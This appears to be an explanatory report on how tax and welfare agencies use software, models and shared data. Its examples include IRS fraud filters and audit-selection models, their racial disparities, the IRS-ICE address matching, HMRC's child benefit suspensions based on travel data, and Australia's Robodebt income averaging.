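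Fraud filters wrongly select some returns because they run too early. In 2024, one filter flagged more returns than the IRS expected because it ran before the agency had enough wage information, according to IRS managers cited in TIGTA's *Final Results of the 2025 Filing Season* (2025). Employers must report wages by January 31, but payers have until March 31 to report pension payments and gambling winnings, and many people file before then. Of the 20 million returns that reported pension or similar retirement income by mid-April 2024, 15 million arrived before the matching record. On TIGTA's recommendation, the IRS agreed to work with the Treasury on asking Congress for an earlier deadline, which the IRS estimates could protect $944 million over ten years.

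The IRS can also wait for the records to arrive. In 2026, it began suspending some suspected fraudulent returns for longer, so that it could consider more records before deciding what to do. This may spare some honest filers a letter, but all honest filers whose returns are suspended wait longer for their refunds.

A taxpayer can avoid some of this by proving her identity before she files. The IRS gives eligible people a six-digit number that only they and the agency know, and including it on a return shows that the owner of the Social Security number filed it. By March 1, 2026, the IRS had issued 6.6 million of these numbers for the year. It sent most by mail, and only 571,000 went to people who asked online.

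### How long does a hold last?

When taxpayers had to verify their identity in 2023 and 2024, the IRS posted their returns an average of 13 days after they passed the check, according to TIGTA, well under the agency's goal of nine weeks. That average excludes the time taxpayers took to pass the check, which TIGTA didn't assess.

Getting that far can be difficult by phone. During the 2026 season, the line for people whose returns the IRS had stopped for suspected identity theft received 2.4 million calls, and employees answered 19% of them, the Taxpayer Advocate Service reports. Some were probably repeat attempts by the same people, so more than 19% of callers may have eventually gotten through. Still, for anyone who can't use the website, the length of the hold may depend on when an employee is available.

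The broadest measure of delay covers all causes, including errors and missing information. About 1.1 million taxpayers received their 2026 refunds later than the IRS's normal processing time, which is three weeks for an electronic return and six for a paper one. They waited about 5.5 weeks on average. These figures cover only returns filed by the end of April whose refunds had been paid, so they exclude refunds that were still frozen. The Taxpayer Advocate Service adds that an unknown number of people had shorter delays within the normal period.

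In all of 2025, about 3.6 million refunds were late, with average waits of seven weeks for electronic returns and 14 for paper ones, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *After ‘Smooth’ 2025 Tax Season, Taxpayer Advocate Anticipates Challenges This Year*. A full year includes slow cases that a spring count leaves out, so the difference from 2026 isn't evidence of an improvement.

### What can "99% accurate" mean?

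Jim Clifford directs Return Integrity and Compliance Services, the IRS unit that detects refund fraud. In *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, published by the government technology news site FedScoop, he describes the IRS as "99% accurate" in thwarting attempted identity-theft refund fraud, "based on all estimates and studies". FedScoop doesn't identify the studies or say what the 99% is a percentage of.

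The figure could be the share of all returns that the filters treat correctly. It can't be the share of stopped returns that are fraudulent, because about half of those are legitimate. About 1.4% of filed returns are wrongly selected, so the share treated correctly would be a little under 99%, and missed fraud would lower it further. But where fraud is rare, a filter that never flagged anything would treat about as many returns correctly.

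Another possibility is the share of identified fraud that the IRS stops before paying. By late April 2025, the IRS had identified 134,000 returns with known fraudulent schemes and stopped 132,000 of them, which TIGTA describes as nearly 99%. The number fits, although TIGTA reports these schemes separately from identity theft. This share is a useful measure of whether the IRS acts in time on fraud it knows about, but it doesn't measure how much fraud the IRS misses, because neither count includes unrecognised fraudulent returns.

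The closest reading of Clifford's words is that the IRS stops 99% of all attempted identity-theft fraud. To support that, the IRS would need to estimate how much fraud got past its filters, perhaps from victims who later came forward or from a random sample of paid refunds. None of TIGTA's figures for 2024 to 2026 measures this. Without that estimate, readers can learn little from the claim about how much fraud gets through, and on any of these readings they can't learn how many honest people had to wait.

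### An estimate of $360 million

Clifford's unit had lost 355 employees, or 18% of its staff, by the end of May 2025. TIGTA warned that the IRS might therefore fail to stop 23,760 returns and nearly $360 million in fraudulent refunds. TIGTA's acting head repeated the dollar figure in a memorandum to the Treasury Secretary, *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Internal Revenue Service* (Hill, 2025), and applied it to the 2026 filing season.

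TIGTA doesn't set out a formula, but its estimate seems to assume that an 18% loss of staff reduces results by 18%. By late April 2025, the IRS had stopped 132,000 fraudulent returns that claimed nearly $2 billion. Eighteen percent of 132,000 is exactly 23,760, and 18% of $2 billion is $360 million.

That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Filters flag returns regardless of how many people work in the unit, and refunds stay unpaid while they wait for a decision, so fewer staff may at first mean longer holds for honest taxpayers, with little extra fraud getting through. But losses could exceed TIGTA's figure if the IRS raises its thresholds so that the remaining employees can keep up, or if it has lost the people who spot new schemes.

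The result also depends heavily on the year chosen. By the same point in 2024, the IRS had stopped $4.1 billion, and 18% of that is nearly $740 million. IRS managers say a delay in adding older returns to the database inflated the 2024 total.

Early results from 2026 are inconclusive. By February 28, the IRS had stopped 32,515 returns with known schemes, worth $613 million, down from 57,022 returns worth $908 million at about the same time in 2025. The fall of about a third in dollars is consistent with what TIGTA feared, but the managers attribute the drop in returns to the longer suspensions. If they are right, many of the cases missing from the 2026 count were still waiting for a decision. The $360 million forecast is little more than a rough indication of scale.

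### Software on both sides of the employee

The IRS already uses a tool that weighs the output of several machine-learning models and flags possible fraud for a person to review, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*. Combining models can reduce the number of legitimate returns that are stopped. Suppose 5,000 of a million returns are fraudulent, and two models with unrelated mistakes each catch 90% of the fraud and flag 1% of the legitimate returns. Requiring both models to flag a return would catch 4,050 fraudulent returns, compared with 4,500 for one model alone, but would stop about 100 legitimate returns instead of 9,950.

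Real models won't do nearly as well, because their mistakes are related. Models trained on the same past cases tend to flag the same honest people, and when an employer files a wage report late, every model lacks that data. The IRS could measure how much combining models helps by comparing the false detection rate of the combined flags with that of each model alone.

The agency is also piloting an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps towards a goal, to handle the work that follows a flag. Employees now organise the correspondence in each case and read what the taxpayer has sent. Clifford told FedScoop that the agent should read the reply, summarise it and build a case, then hand the case to an employee when it is ready for a decision. He said people would still make the judgments. He gave no date for deployment. The IRS plans to extend the agent to other areas if the pilot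 succeeds.

This could shorten some holds, since replies have to wait for someone to read them. It wouldn't help people who never received the letter, and it would do nothing about the half of flagged returns that shouldn't have been flagged.

It would also change what the employee sees. Suppose Dana has recently married and sends in a utility bill in her old name with her marriage certificate. If the agent's summary mentions the mismatched name but leaves out the certificate, the employee may reject the bill without knowing about the certificate. The employee could open the original pages, but people tend to accept a system's output without enough checking, and reading every page would use up much of the time the agent is supposed to save. A fair test would give the same replies to employees with and without the agent's summary and compare how often each group released legitimate refunds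 and stopped fraudulent ones.

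## Should a model or an official choose whom to audit?

The Dependent Database, IRS software that checks returns against custody and birth records, selects most of the returns audited over the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a credit for lower earners, without requiring an official to read them first. Employees have more say over which large businesses and partnerships to audit. Evidence from both kinds of audit suggests that the results depend less on whether software or employees choose than on what the IRS is looking for and whether it learns from past audits.

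### From a claim to an audit letter

The process begins each month, when the IRS division that handles these credits decides how many audits to open and of what types. Its planning tool uses past audits to predict how much money new ones will bring in, how long they will take and how many taxpayers will reply. IRS officials told GAO that in recent years the planners had aimed to maximize revenue. In the fiscal 2023 plan, 78% of the audits were of returns claiming the EITC.

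Returns then go through the Dependent Database's rules. Luis claims the credit for his son, but the custody registry still lists him as the noncustodial parent, so a rule flags his return. Other rules cover duplicate taxpayer numbers, filing status, types of income and the size of the credits.

A model next scores each flagged return by how likely an audit is to change it. The version the IRS used from 2009 until 2024 had its own rules, drawn from patterns in old audit results. Each rule had a confidence value, an estimate of how reliably it predicted the outcome. The system ranks the returns by score and opens audits from the top until it has filled the planned workload.

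The cut-off for an audit depends on staffing rather than on a fixed level of suspicion. Suppose the plan has room for 10,000 audits and Luis's return ranks 9,400th. He gets a letter, and the IRS freezes his credit. If the division loses staff and cuts the plan to 9,000, he gets his refund without an audit, even though his return and score are the same.

In manual classification, the older method, an employee reads a return, decides whether to audit it and picks the items to examine. The division still chooses some audits this way. The employees who carry out the audits don't write the selection rules or plan the workload, which makes it harder for any of them to target a particular person.

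### A score that could fall as the evidence grew

GAO's 2024 examination of this system found a flaw in the scoring. Because the score depended on both the total of the confidence values and the number of rules triggered, a return could, under certain conditions, score lower than another even though it had triggered all the same rules and more.

GAO did not publish the formula, but an average would behave this way. For example, a return that triggers two rules with confidence values of 0.9 and 0.8 would average 0.85. A second return that triggers those two rules and a third at 0.4 would average 0.70. With a cut-off at 0.80, the IRS would audit the first return and skip the second, which has more signs of error. A formula that raised the score for every rule triggered would not have this problem.

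Some of the IRS's risk scores differed by sex, although its manual prohibits sex discrimination. The IRS had not updated these scores since it introduced the Dependent Database in 2001. GAO doesn't report which sex scored higher. The difference might once have reflected real patterns, such as how often mothers and fathers lived with their children. But if the scores were higher for men, Luis would be more likely to face an audit because of how other men's families lived more than twenty years ago.

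IRS managers, programmers and other staff met every year to review the system. They discussed the previous year's results and any new laws, and kept detailed notes. According to the notes, they looked at some rules, but GAO found no evidence of a systematic, comprehensive review of all the rules and filters. When GAO asked for proof that the rules were valid, the IRS supplied a 2001 assessment that didn't explain why the rules had been chosen.

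IRS officials replied that most of the rules check legal conditions, such as whether the child lived with the claimant, and that the agency had regularly evaluated how the rules performed. This is a fair defence of keeping a rule, since a legal test can stay the same for decades, but a weaker defence of the scores, which depend on how families live and how good the records are, both of which change.

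### Why a low no-change rate can mislead

The IRS judged the system mainly by its no-change rate, the share of audits that end without a change to the return. The IRS counts default audits as changes. In a default audit, it closes the case against the taxpayer because the taxpayer did not reply, sent an insufficient reply, or never signed the final report. A low no-change rate therefore does not necessarily show that auditors are spending their time well and leaving honest taxpayers alone.

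Suppose the IRS closes 100 audits, of which 14 end in no change and 30 are defaults. The no-change rate is 14%, or 20% (14 of 70) if the defaults are excluded. GAO also asked for a rate that excludes only audits in which the taxpayer never replied. These made up about 60% of default audits in fiscal 2023. At that share, 18 of the 30 would be excluded, and the rate would be 17% (14 of 82). Nobody knows how many of the 30 returns in the default audits were correct. If all of them were, 44 of the 100 returns needed no correction.

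Whether defaults count in the no-change rate matters for the next round of audits, because the planning tool is based on the assumption that future results will resemble past ones. Suppose one type of return produces 10 no-change results and 50 defaults in every 100 audits, and another produces 14 and 10. With defaults included, the first type looks like the better target because its no-change rate is 10%, compared with 14% for the second. Without them, the rates are 20% and about 16%, so the second type looks better. An agency that aims for a low rate with defaults included may end up choosing people who don't answer letters.

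IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely than others to respond to the agency's letters. GAO adds that low-income taxpayers move more often, are more likely to have limited English and may have no bank account to help them prove their income and expenses. IRS officials said their estimates overstate noncompliance to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and others. Even if that is true, a system that favours returns likely to end in default would still select more Black taxpayers.

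The IRS replaced the scoring model in 2024 with one that uses modern machine learning. In a pilot, the new model picked largely different returns and a smaller share of its audits ended with no change, but a high share ended in default. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from selecting people who don't reply. The revenue measured in the pilot doesn't rule this out, because the IRS usually keeps the credit after a default audit and presumably counts it as revenue.

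GAO made six recommendations, and the IRS agreed to all of them. In July 2026, GAO still listed all six as open. The latest IRS replies GAO had published were from January 2025.

| GAO's recommendation | The IRS's reply in January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Calculate the no-change rate with all defaults, without them, and without only those where nobody replied | It would present all three rates at its June 2025 review |
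| Write guidance on using research about fairness when planning the workload | It would do this in the fiscal 2026 plan, due in January 2026 |
| Review the models' data, assumptions and other parts systematically | It had begun a process in January 2023 that could take three to four years |
| Write guidance on checking the system for demographic bias | It was developing this and expected to finish by September 2025 |
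| Use more measures than the no-change rate | It had reviewed the revenue that each rule protected |
| Assess the reliability of the custody registry and the birth records | It expected to finish by July 2025 |

The IRS may have acted on a recommendation that is still open, because GAO asks for documents and decides whether the work is enough before closing it. But the IRS's own target dates had passed for four of the six recommendations.

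### Measuring a racial gap without data on race

The IRS doesn't collect data on race, so its software can't select people by race directly. The software can still select one group more often if it relies on features more common in that group. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000. They used first names, surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black.

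They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. For example, suppose the IRS audits 5 of 100 taxpayers who each have an 80% chance of being Black, and 2 of another 100 who each have a 20% chance.

The first method divides each taxpayer between the two groups according to those chances. Of the 5 audits, 4 count towards Black taxpayers and 1 towards others. Of the 2 audits, 0.4 count towards Black taxpayers and 1.6 towards others. Each group has 100 taxpayers, so the audit rate is 4.4% for Black taxpayers and 2.6% for others, a gap of 1.8 percentage points.

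The second method fits a straight line. The audit rate rises by 3 points as the chance that a taxpayer is Black rises from 20% to 80%, so it would rise by 5 points as that chance rises from 0% to 100%.

The first method underestimates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with similar names and neighbourhoods, because it treats them all alike. The second overestimates the gap if it attributes to race the effect of something else associated with names and neighbourhoods, such as low income. If both are true, the real gap lies between the two estimates. To check this, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which list people's self-reported race. Both errors went in the expected direction, for taxpayers overall and for those claiming the EITC.

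By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a ratio of 2.9. By the higher estimate, the ratio was 4.7. The researchers found similar results for other years between 2010 and 2018, and when they estimated race from location alone. GAO judged the study reliable enough to use but noted limits. For example, the data on first names came from mortgage records, which may not represent people who don't own homes.

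In the study's main breakdown, 70% to 73% of the racial gap in audit rates comes from differences among EITC claimants, where the IRS audited Black people at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. (GAO's figure of 78% comes from an earlier draft.) Only about a fifth of the gap arises because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often and the IRS audits claimants more. Other breakdowns put the share from differences among claimants as low as 32% or as high as 83%. Of the gap among claimants, 78.5% came from audits that the Dependent Database had selected. The difference in audit rates was largest among unmarried men with dependents, at more than four percentage points.

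In May 2023, the IRS commissioner wrote that initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face more audits than their share of the population would suggest (The Washington Times, 2023). Journal of Accountancy's *Research finds algorithms unscrupulous preparers behind audit bias* reports that Tom Hertz, an IRS researcher, said follow-up work had reproduced the gap, which was fairly stable over time.

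Hertz also co-wrote the original study, and both studies had to estimate race, so the follow-up is not fully independent. Elzayn and colleagues cite a separate working paper that found the gap among residents of certain tax-subsidised apartments. The IRS's researchers said possible causes included outdated models and incomplete data on where children live and how they are related to the claimant. The agency said it would conduct fewer mail audits focused on the EITC and certain similar credits.

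### The choice of what to look for

The IRS has a strong reason to audit people who claim the EITC. It estimated that 42% to 49% of returns with the credit claimed it incorrectly from 2006 to 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race*. But that error rate doesn't explain why the IRS audits Black claimants more often. Elzayn and colleagues found that, among claimants with similar amounts of unreported tax, the IRS still audited Black claimants more often than others.

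Ordinary audit records couldn't explain the gap, because they show errors only on returns the IRS had already chosen to audit. The researchers therefore used nearly 72,000 research audits from 2010 to 2014, in which the IRS picked taxpayers at random and checked almost every line of their returns. They used these audits to simulate other ways of choosing the same share of EITC returns, 1.45%.

They compared targeting overclaimed credits, the stated aim of the Dependent Database, with targeting all unreported tax, including tax on hidden income. For each target, they ranked returns first by a model's prediction and then by the actual error, which no tax authority could know in advance. The table uses the lower of their two estimates of the racial gap.

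| How the IRS chooses EITC returns to audit | Share of Black claimants audited | Share of other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual selection for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted unreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual unreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reverses the gap, even though a model ranks the returns in both cases, because each target leads to returns with different mistakes. Returns with large credit overclaims usually list a child whom the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim. About 27% of Black claimants make this error, compared with about 16% of other claimants. Lower marriage rates probably contribute, because an unmarried person generally can't claim a partner's child even if they help support the child. The largest amounts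 of unreported tax usually come from people with business income who report so little of it that they appear to qualify for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black.

The target doesn't explain the whole gap, because the gap was smaller when the simulation ranked returns by their actual overclaims than in the IRS's real selection. Some of the rest may come from poor predictions. For instance, birth records are more likely to lack the father's name when a Black taxpayer claims the child, which makes it harder for software to confirm a father's valid claim.

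A model that predicts all unreported tax, rather than only credit overclaims, would find more money per audit. Returns selected this way had an average of $10,164 in unreported tax, compared with $5,952 for returns selected by predicted overclaims. The audits would also cost more, because auditing an EITC return takes about $370 of staff time if the return has substantial business income and about $23 otherwise. Changing the target would raise the share of audits with substantial business income from 3% to 93%, and the average cost per audit from about $33 to about $345.

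If the IRS can expand its audit budget, the extra $4,200 found per audit easily justifies the extra $312 in cost. With a fixed budget, the choice is harder, because the cost of one audit under the wider target would pay for about ten aimed at credits, which by these averages would find nearly $60,000. This comparison is rough, because an IRS that did fewer audits would keep only the most promising, and credit audits cost little partly because some close when the taxpayer doesn't reply. Elzayn and colleagues report that their overall pattern holds when they allow for costs, and they accept that switching to the wider target would probably mean fewer EITC audits in the short term.

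The simulations leave out some practical limits, such as which issues the IRS can examine by mail. They also use data from before the IRS replaced its scoring model, so they can't show how large the gap is under the new one. But they suggest that a better algorithm with the same target would leave much of the gap in place.

### Do the newer models beat the employees they replaced?

TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) covers models for individual returns outside the Dependent Database and for corporate and large partnership returns. Employees used to choose which items to audit by reading individual returns that an older scoring system had selected. One of the models now does this work. It estimates what each line of a return should contain, compares this with what the taxpayer reported and sends the auditor the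 three issues it rates as riskiest. The auditor can drop any of them or add others.

The IRS gave two reasons for the change. Employees made different choices when they classified the same returns, and they couldn't audit returns while they were classifying them. The agency moved 14 of these employees to audit work and estimated that this could bring in another $26.1 million a year, or about $1.9 million each. That money would come from additional audits, so the estimate doesn't show that the model chooses better issues than the employees did. The IRS ran a controlled trial to compare the two, but TIGTA's public report doesn't give the result.

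The employees' inconsistency is a weakness, since whether a taxpayer has to justify a deduction shouldn't depend on who read the return. A model treats identical returns alike, but if it makes a mistake on one, it makes the same mistake on all of them.

A second model for individual returns would choose whom to audit. In a pilot, it found more tax per hour of audit work, but a larger share of its audits ended with no change to the tax owed. The IRS had not decided whether to use it when TIGTA reported in May 2025. Suppose the existing method selects ten returns, of which two are correct and eight understate the tax by $5,000 each. The new model also selects ten, of which five are correct and five understate the tax by $20,000 each. The new model finds $100,000 instead of $40,000, but five people who filed correctly go through an audit instead of two. Whether that is an improvement depends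 on how much weight the IRS gives to the burden on people who did nothing wrong.

These models learn from the current year's returns and flag entries that don't fit the rest of the return. This helps the IRS notice kinds of error that past audits never covered. But an unusual entry can be correct, as when someone really did have a $40,000 medical bill, and only an audit can establish whether it is.

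TIGTA therefore wanted the IRS to use audit results to improve the models. If an issue the model recommends rarely leads to a change, the IRS could stop recommending it. If auditors keep adding an issue the model missed and it brings in tax, the IRS could train the model to find it. TIGTA also found that the IRS had tested its models before using them but had no adequate process for showing whether the models, once in use, did better than the earlier methods. The IRS agreed to set up such monitoring, subject to staffing.

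Part of the difficulty is that most audit results arrive too late to improve the model's choices for the same tax year. Audits of 2021 individual returns began in October 2022 at the earliest, and few had finished by February 2023, when the model made its last run for that year. Audits of the corporations took more than a year on average, and those of large partnerships can take several. Results from one year can still improve the model for a later year if the tax law hasn't changed too much.

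GAO's findings show how this kind of feedback can go wrong. If the IRS counts default audits as proof of error, a model trained on the results may learn to find people who don't reply. Audit results also provide no information about returns the model never selected. The IRS can reduce the first problem by recording defaults separately and the second by auditing some returns at random. After an earlier GAO report, the IRS began reviewing a sample of large partnerships its model had rated as having no risks.

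### Where an official's judgment helps

An official can improve the choice only by knowing or noticing something the model doesn't account for. In Luis's case, an employee who read his return before the letter went out would see the same outdated custody record and probably select him too. Only his son's school records would help, and the IRS doesn't get those until it asks for them. For family credits, better data and a different target would probably improve selection more than having an employee approve each case.

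Complex business returns leave more room for judgment. Some partnerships consist of many layers of other partnerships with thousands of partners, and an experienced auditor may recognise as ordinary an arrangement that a model would flag as unusual. The IRS identified 1,617 potential large partnerships for 2021. It sent 150 returns to employees for classification and selected 79 of them for audit, along with three others. TIGTA doesn't say why the other 71 weren't selected, so some may have been sound and others too costly to pursue. The results of the 82 audits were not yet available.

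For medium-sized corporations, the IRS has employees review the model's selections without seeing the scores, so they have to form their own view of each return. The IRS could use their choices to test the model. It would need to audit some returns that only the model rated as risky and some that only the employees did, then compare how much tax each group owed and how many of the returns were correct. But the division in charge had no specific data on the results of audits of the returns this model selected.

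## What goes wrong when data from other agencies trigger tax decisions?

Many of the records that trigger a letter, a hold or an audit come from outside the tax authority. A bank reported interest earned by Dana's father as hers, and a custody registry still lists Luis as the noncustodial parent. Governments want more of these exchanges and often call the aim interoperability, meaning that systems exchange data that each can act on. Jim Clifford, whose IRS unit is piloting an AI agent for fraud cases, has called for more interoperability.

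When a system acts on another agency's record, it also acts on any error in it. The record may belong to the wrong person, as the father's interest did. It may be out of date, like the custody order. Or it may be correct and current but not show what the tax authority needs to know, because the other agency collected it for its own purposes.

### How software decides that two records are the same person

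Data matching is easiest when both records have the same taxpayer number. If one lacks the number, or someone may have mistyped it, the software has to compare names, birth dates and addresses. Exact matching accepts a pair of records only if the chosen fields are identical. Approximate matching scores how similar the fields are and accepts any pair above a threshold.

Suppose a European tax authority tells the IRS that Anna Berg received $900 in interest. She and the other taxpayer below are invented.

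| | Name | Date of birth | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming report | Anna Berg | 03/04/1990 | 12 Oak Ave. |
| Taxpayer A | Anna Berg | April 3, 1990 | 12 Oak Avenue |
| Taxpayer B | Anna Berg | March 4, 1990 | 80 Hill Road |

Exact matching can miss the right taxpayer and select the wrong one. For example, a European authority may report interest earned by taxpayer A and write the birth date with the day first. If the American software reads the month first, an exact match on name and birth date can select taxpayer B, who has the same name, and she gets a letter about interest she never earned. An exact match on name and address may find nobody because one record has "Ave." and the other has "Avenue."

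An approximate match might give 40 points for the name, 40 for the birth date and 20 for the address, and accept any score of 80 or more. If the software treats "Ave." and "Avenue" as the same, A scores 60 and B scores 80, so B still gets the letter. If it also gives 30 points for a date with the day and month swapped, A scores 90. Both women now pass, and the software can send the case to an employee instead of choosing between them. Raising the threshold to 90 would leave only A, but it would also reject every true match for people who had moved.

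### Addresses for immigration enforcement

The IRS faced these problems on a large scale in 2025, when US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked it for people's addresses. The result affected people's confidentiality rather than their tax. The IRS may disclose taxpayer information only if the taxpayer or the law allows it. An agreement signed in April 2025 relied on a legal exception for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The acting IRS commissioner resigned over the agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal* (2026).

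In June 2025, ICE sent the IRS more than 1.2 million records and asked for each person's last known address. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), the IRS wrote a program to match the records and, in August, supplied addresses for 47,289 people by its own count. TIGTA counted 46,965.

The program was supposed to reject any request that lacked a valid address. But it checked only that the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, the length of a ZIP code. It didn't check whether the ZIP code existed, so 99999 passed. A five-digit house number passed too, even if the address had no ZIP code. To illustrate the format of other entries the program accepted, TIGTA gives text such as "FAILED TO PROVIDE", followed by a state and a meaningless number. Requiring each address to end in a real ZIP code for the right state would have caught every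 example TIGTA gives.

An entry like that could hardly have matched an address in the IRS's files. These requests presumably succeeded because ICE had also supplied a taxpayer number. When a request included one, the program checked the tax account for recent activity and compared the names.

In other respects, the program was too strict. When there was no taxpayer number, it required the name and address to match exactly, and "AVE" didn't match "AVE." with a full stop. Even with a number, "Jane Mary Doe" didn't match "Jane Doe". ICE made this worse by putting whole addresses in a single field and writing names in several ways.

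TIGTA looked for examples of these errors and didn't count them all. After it raised its concerns in late 2025, the IRS reviewed the data by hand and estimated that ICE's address was incomplete or insufficient for less than 5% of the people matched, or fewer than about 2,400. In February 2026, a federal judge wrote that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", which is the number of addresses it disclosed through taxpayer-number matching, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog flags security issues with IRS-ICE data-sharing agreement*. Neither figure measures how often the IRS disclosed the wrong person's address, since a request with a bad address may still have led to the right person.

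The courts have treated the agreement separately from how the IRS carried it out. In another lawsuit, a judge concluded that the agreement itself was lawful, and in February 2026 an appeals court upheld the refusal to temporarily block it.

ICE also had unresolved findings from a 2023 review of how it protected tax data, and it had missed three half-yearly deadlines for reporting its progress. The IRS told TIGTA that ICE has agreed not to use the addresses while the lawsuits continue. The IRS had sent the addresses months before a manual review confirmed the problem. If employees had checked a few hundred matches first, they would probably have noticed the placeholder entries.

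### Child benefit and missing return flights

HMRC, the UK's tax authority, also pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but they may have no contact with HMRC between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so a family that moves abroad can keep receiving the benefit for years. To find such families, HMRC had the Home Office, the interior ministry, match claimants against airline data and list those who appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks.

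The Home Office had warned that travel data alone couldn't establish where someone lived, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). In a 2024 pilot, experienced HMRC staff therefore looked for each person in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and tax. They removed 527 of 4,183 matches because the person evidently still worked in the UK. HMRC suspended the other 3,656 claims and found 61% of them ineligible.

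For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC moved the PAYE check from the start of the process to the end. The experienced staff weren't available in time, and HMRC thought the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. Operational staff made the decision at a workshop, and no senior official was responsible for the whole project. By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 families, who found out from the letter asking them to prove they lived in the UK.

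The travel data came mainly from passenger details that airlines submit before departure, so they showed who planned to fly. One family booked a trip to Portugal for October 2023 but cancelled it because of a serious illness. HMRC wrote to them two years later, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry*. The data also covered only flights, so a person who flew out and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. The same happened to people in Northern Ireland who flew back to Dublin and drove across the border.

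The period searched had also grown from one year to five. HMRC hadn't planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made it more likely that HMRC would question a parent about an absence that ended before the child was born.

By late July 2026, HMRC had closed about 23,700 of the cases. About 14,400 of the families were eligible and 9,300 were not, according to a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026). So about 61% of the suspensions in closed cases had affected families who were entitled to the money. In Northern Ireland, the share was 90%, or 744 of 826.

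The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a lower figure of "over 8000" eligible claimants, which appears to leave out 5,327 people whom HMRC cleared when it brought back a simpler PAYE check that autumn. HMRC could have spared those families the suspension by using records it already held.

Some of the 14,400 families may be ineligible, because HMRC began to accept confirmation by phone without documents. HMRC also ended the benefit for people who didn't reply, so some of the 9,300 may be eligible.

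HMRC told the auditors that its staff had suspended the payments manually, without automated decision-making. Staff involvement didn't protect the families, because the staff worked from the travel data without first checking the employment records. MPs on the Treasury Committee called HMRC's approach "cavalier", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*.

When HMRC restarted the project in March 2026, it put the PAYE check back at the start and added ferry and rail data. It excluded people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland and children born after the absence. Families now get a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything, and the forms are shorter. By late July, HMRC had closed about 650 of the 4,100 new cases and found almost half of the families ineligible. The final ineligible share could be higher, because HMRC closed most of the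 eligible cases before the others in the initial rollout.

### A year's pay divided by 26

Australia's Robodebt scheme sent data in the other direction, from the tax office to a welfare agency. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. The Department of Human Services compared the income that benefit recipients had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. For three financial years alone, the comparison flagged 866,857 possible overpayments, according to a passage reposted by Self-Employed Australia.

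The benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax data gave a total for the year or for a period of employment. The department asked recipients to explain any difference. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights, as the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) sets out.

Suppose Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, or $26,000 over 13 fortnights. In January, she stops working to study, correctly declares no income, and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The rules, simplified here, reduce the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $300.

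Averaging spreads the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the financial year, so Mia appears to earn $1,000 in each of them. That is $700 above the limit, which would cut her benefit by $350, to $150. Over the 13 fortnights of her claim, the system calculates an overpayment of $4,550, although she owes nothing.

In a very similar real case, Deanna Amato had worked full-time for half the year and then claimed a student benefit, and the department averaged her pay over the whole year. Her 2019 lawsuit led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, according to the tax policy site Austaxpolicy. Averaging is reliable only for people whose pay is steady, and nearly 40% of Australia's casual workers didn't work the same hours every week in 2014, according to the same site.

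The tax office's figure for Mia was correct, up to date for the year in question and matched to the right person, so a better matching program would not have helped her. The department needed fortnightly figures but used an annual total, which doesn't show how much fell in each fortnight.

About 526,000 people received debt notices, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, found that the department's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful.

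Before the scheme, employees reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand. Without them, the department could process about that many in a week. The commission concluded that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. An employee looking at Mia's file could have noticed that her claim began when her job ended, or asked the employer for her payslips.

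But an employee told to average Mia's pay would have arrived at the same $4,550. Services Australia, the department's successor, lists the early version of the scheme as a manual process. To help Mia, an employee would have needed the time and authority to look for evidence of when she earned the money.

None of the 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) would end data exchange between the two agencies. The commission told the government to get legal advice on the whole exchange and to document every step. Where software makes decisions, the commission recommended a clear way to seek review, a plain-language explanation and published rules that outside experts could examine.

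### The case for sharing more data

Supporters of wider sharing can cite HMRC's estimate that even the badly run first rollout saved £60 million. The pilot found that 61% of claims were ineligible, compared with 50% in HMRC's other child benefit checks. The National Audit Office urged HMRC not to be put off by the experience. It has also found that public bodies struggle to share data to tackle fraud even when the law allows it. HMRC began talking to the Home Office in 2021 but couldn't start its pilot until 2024.

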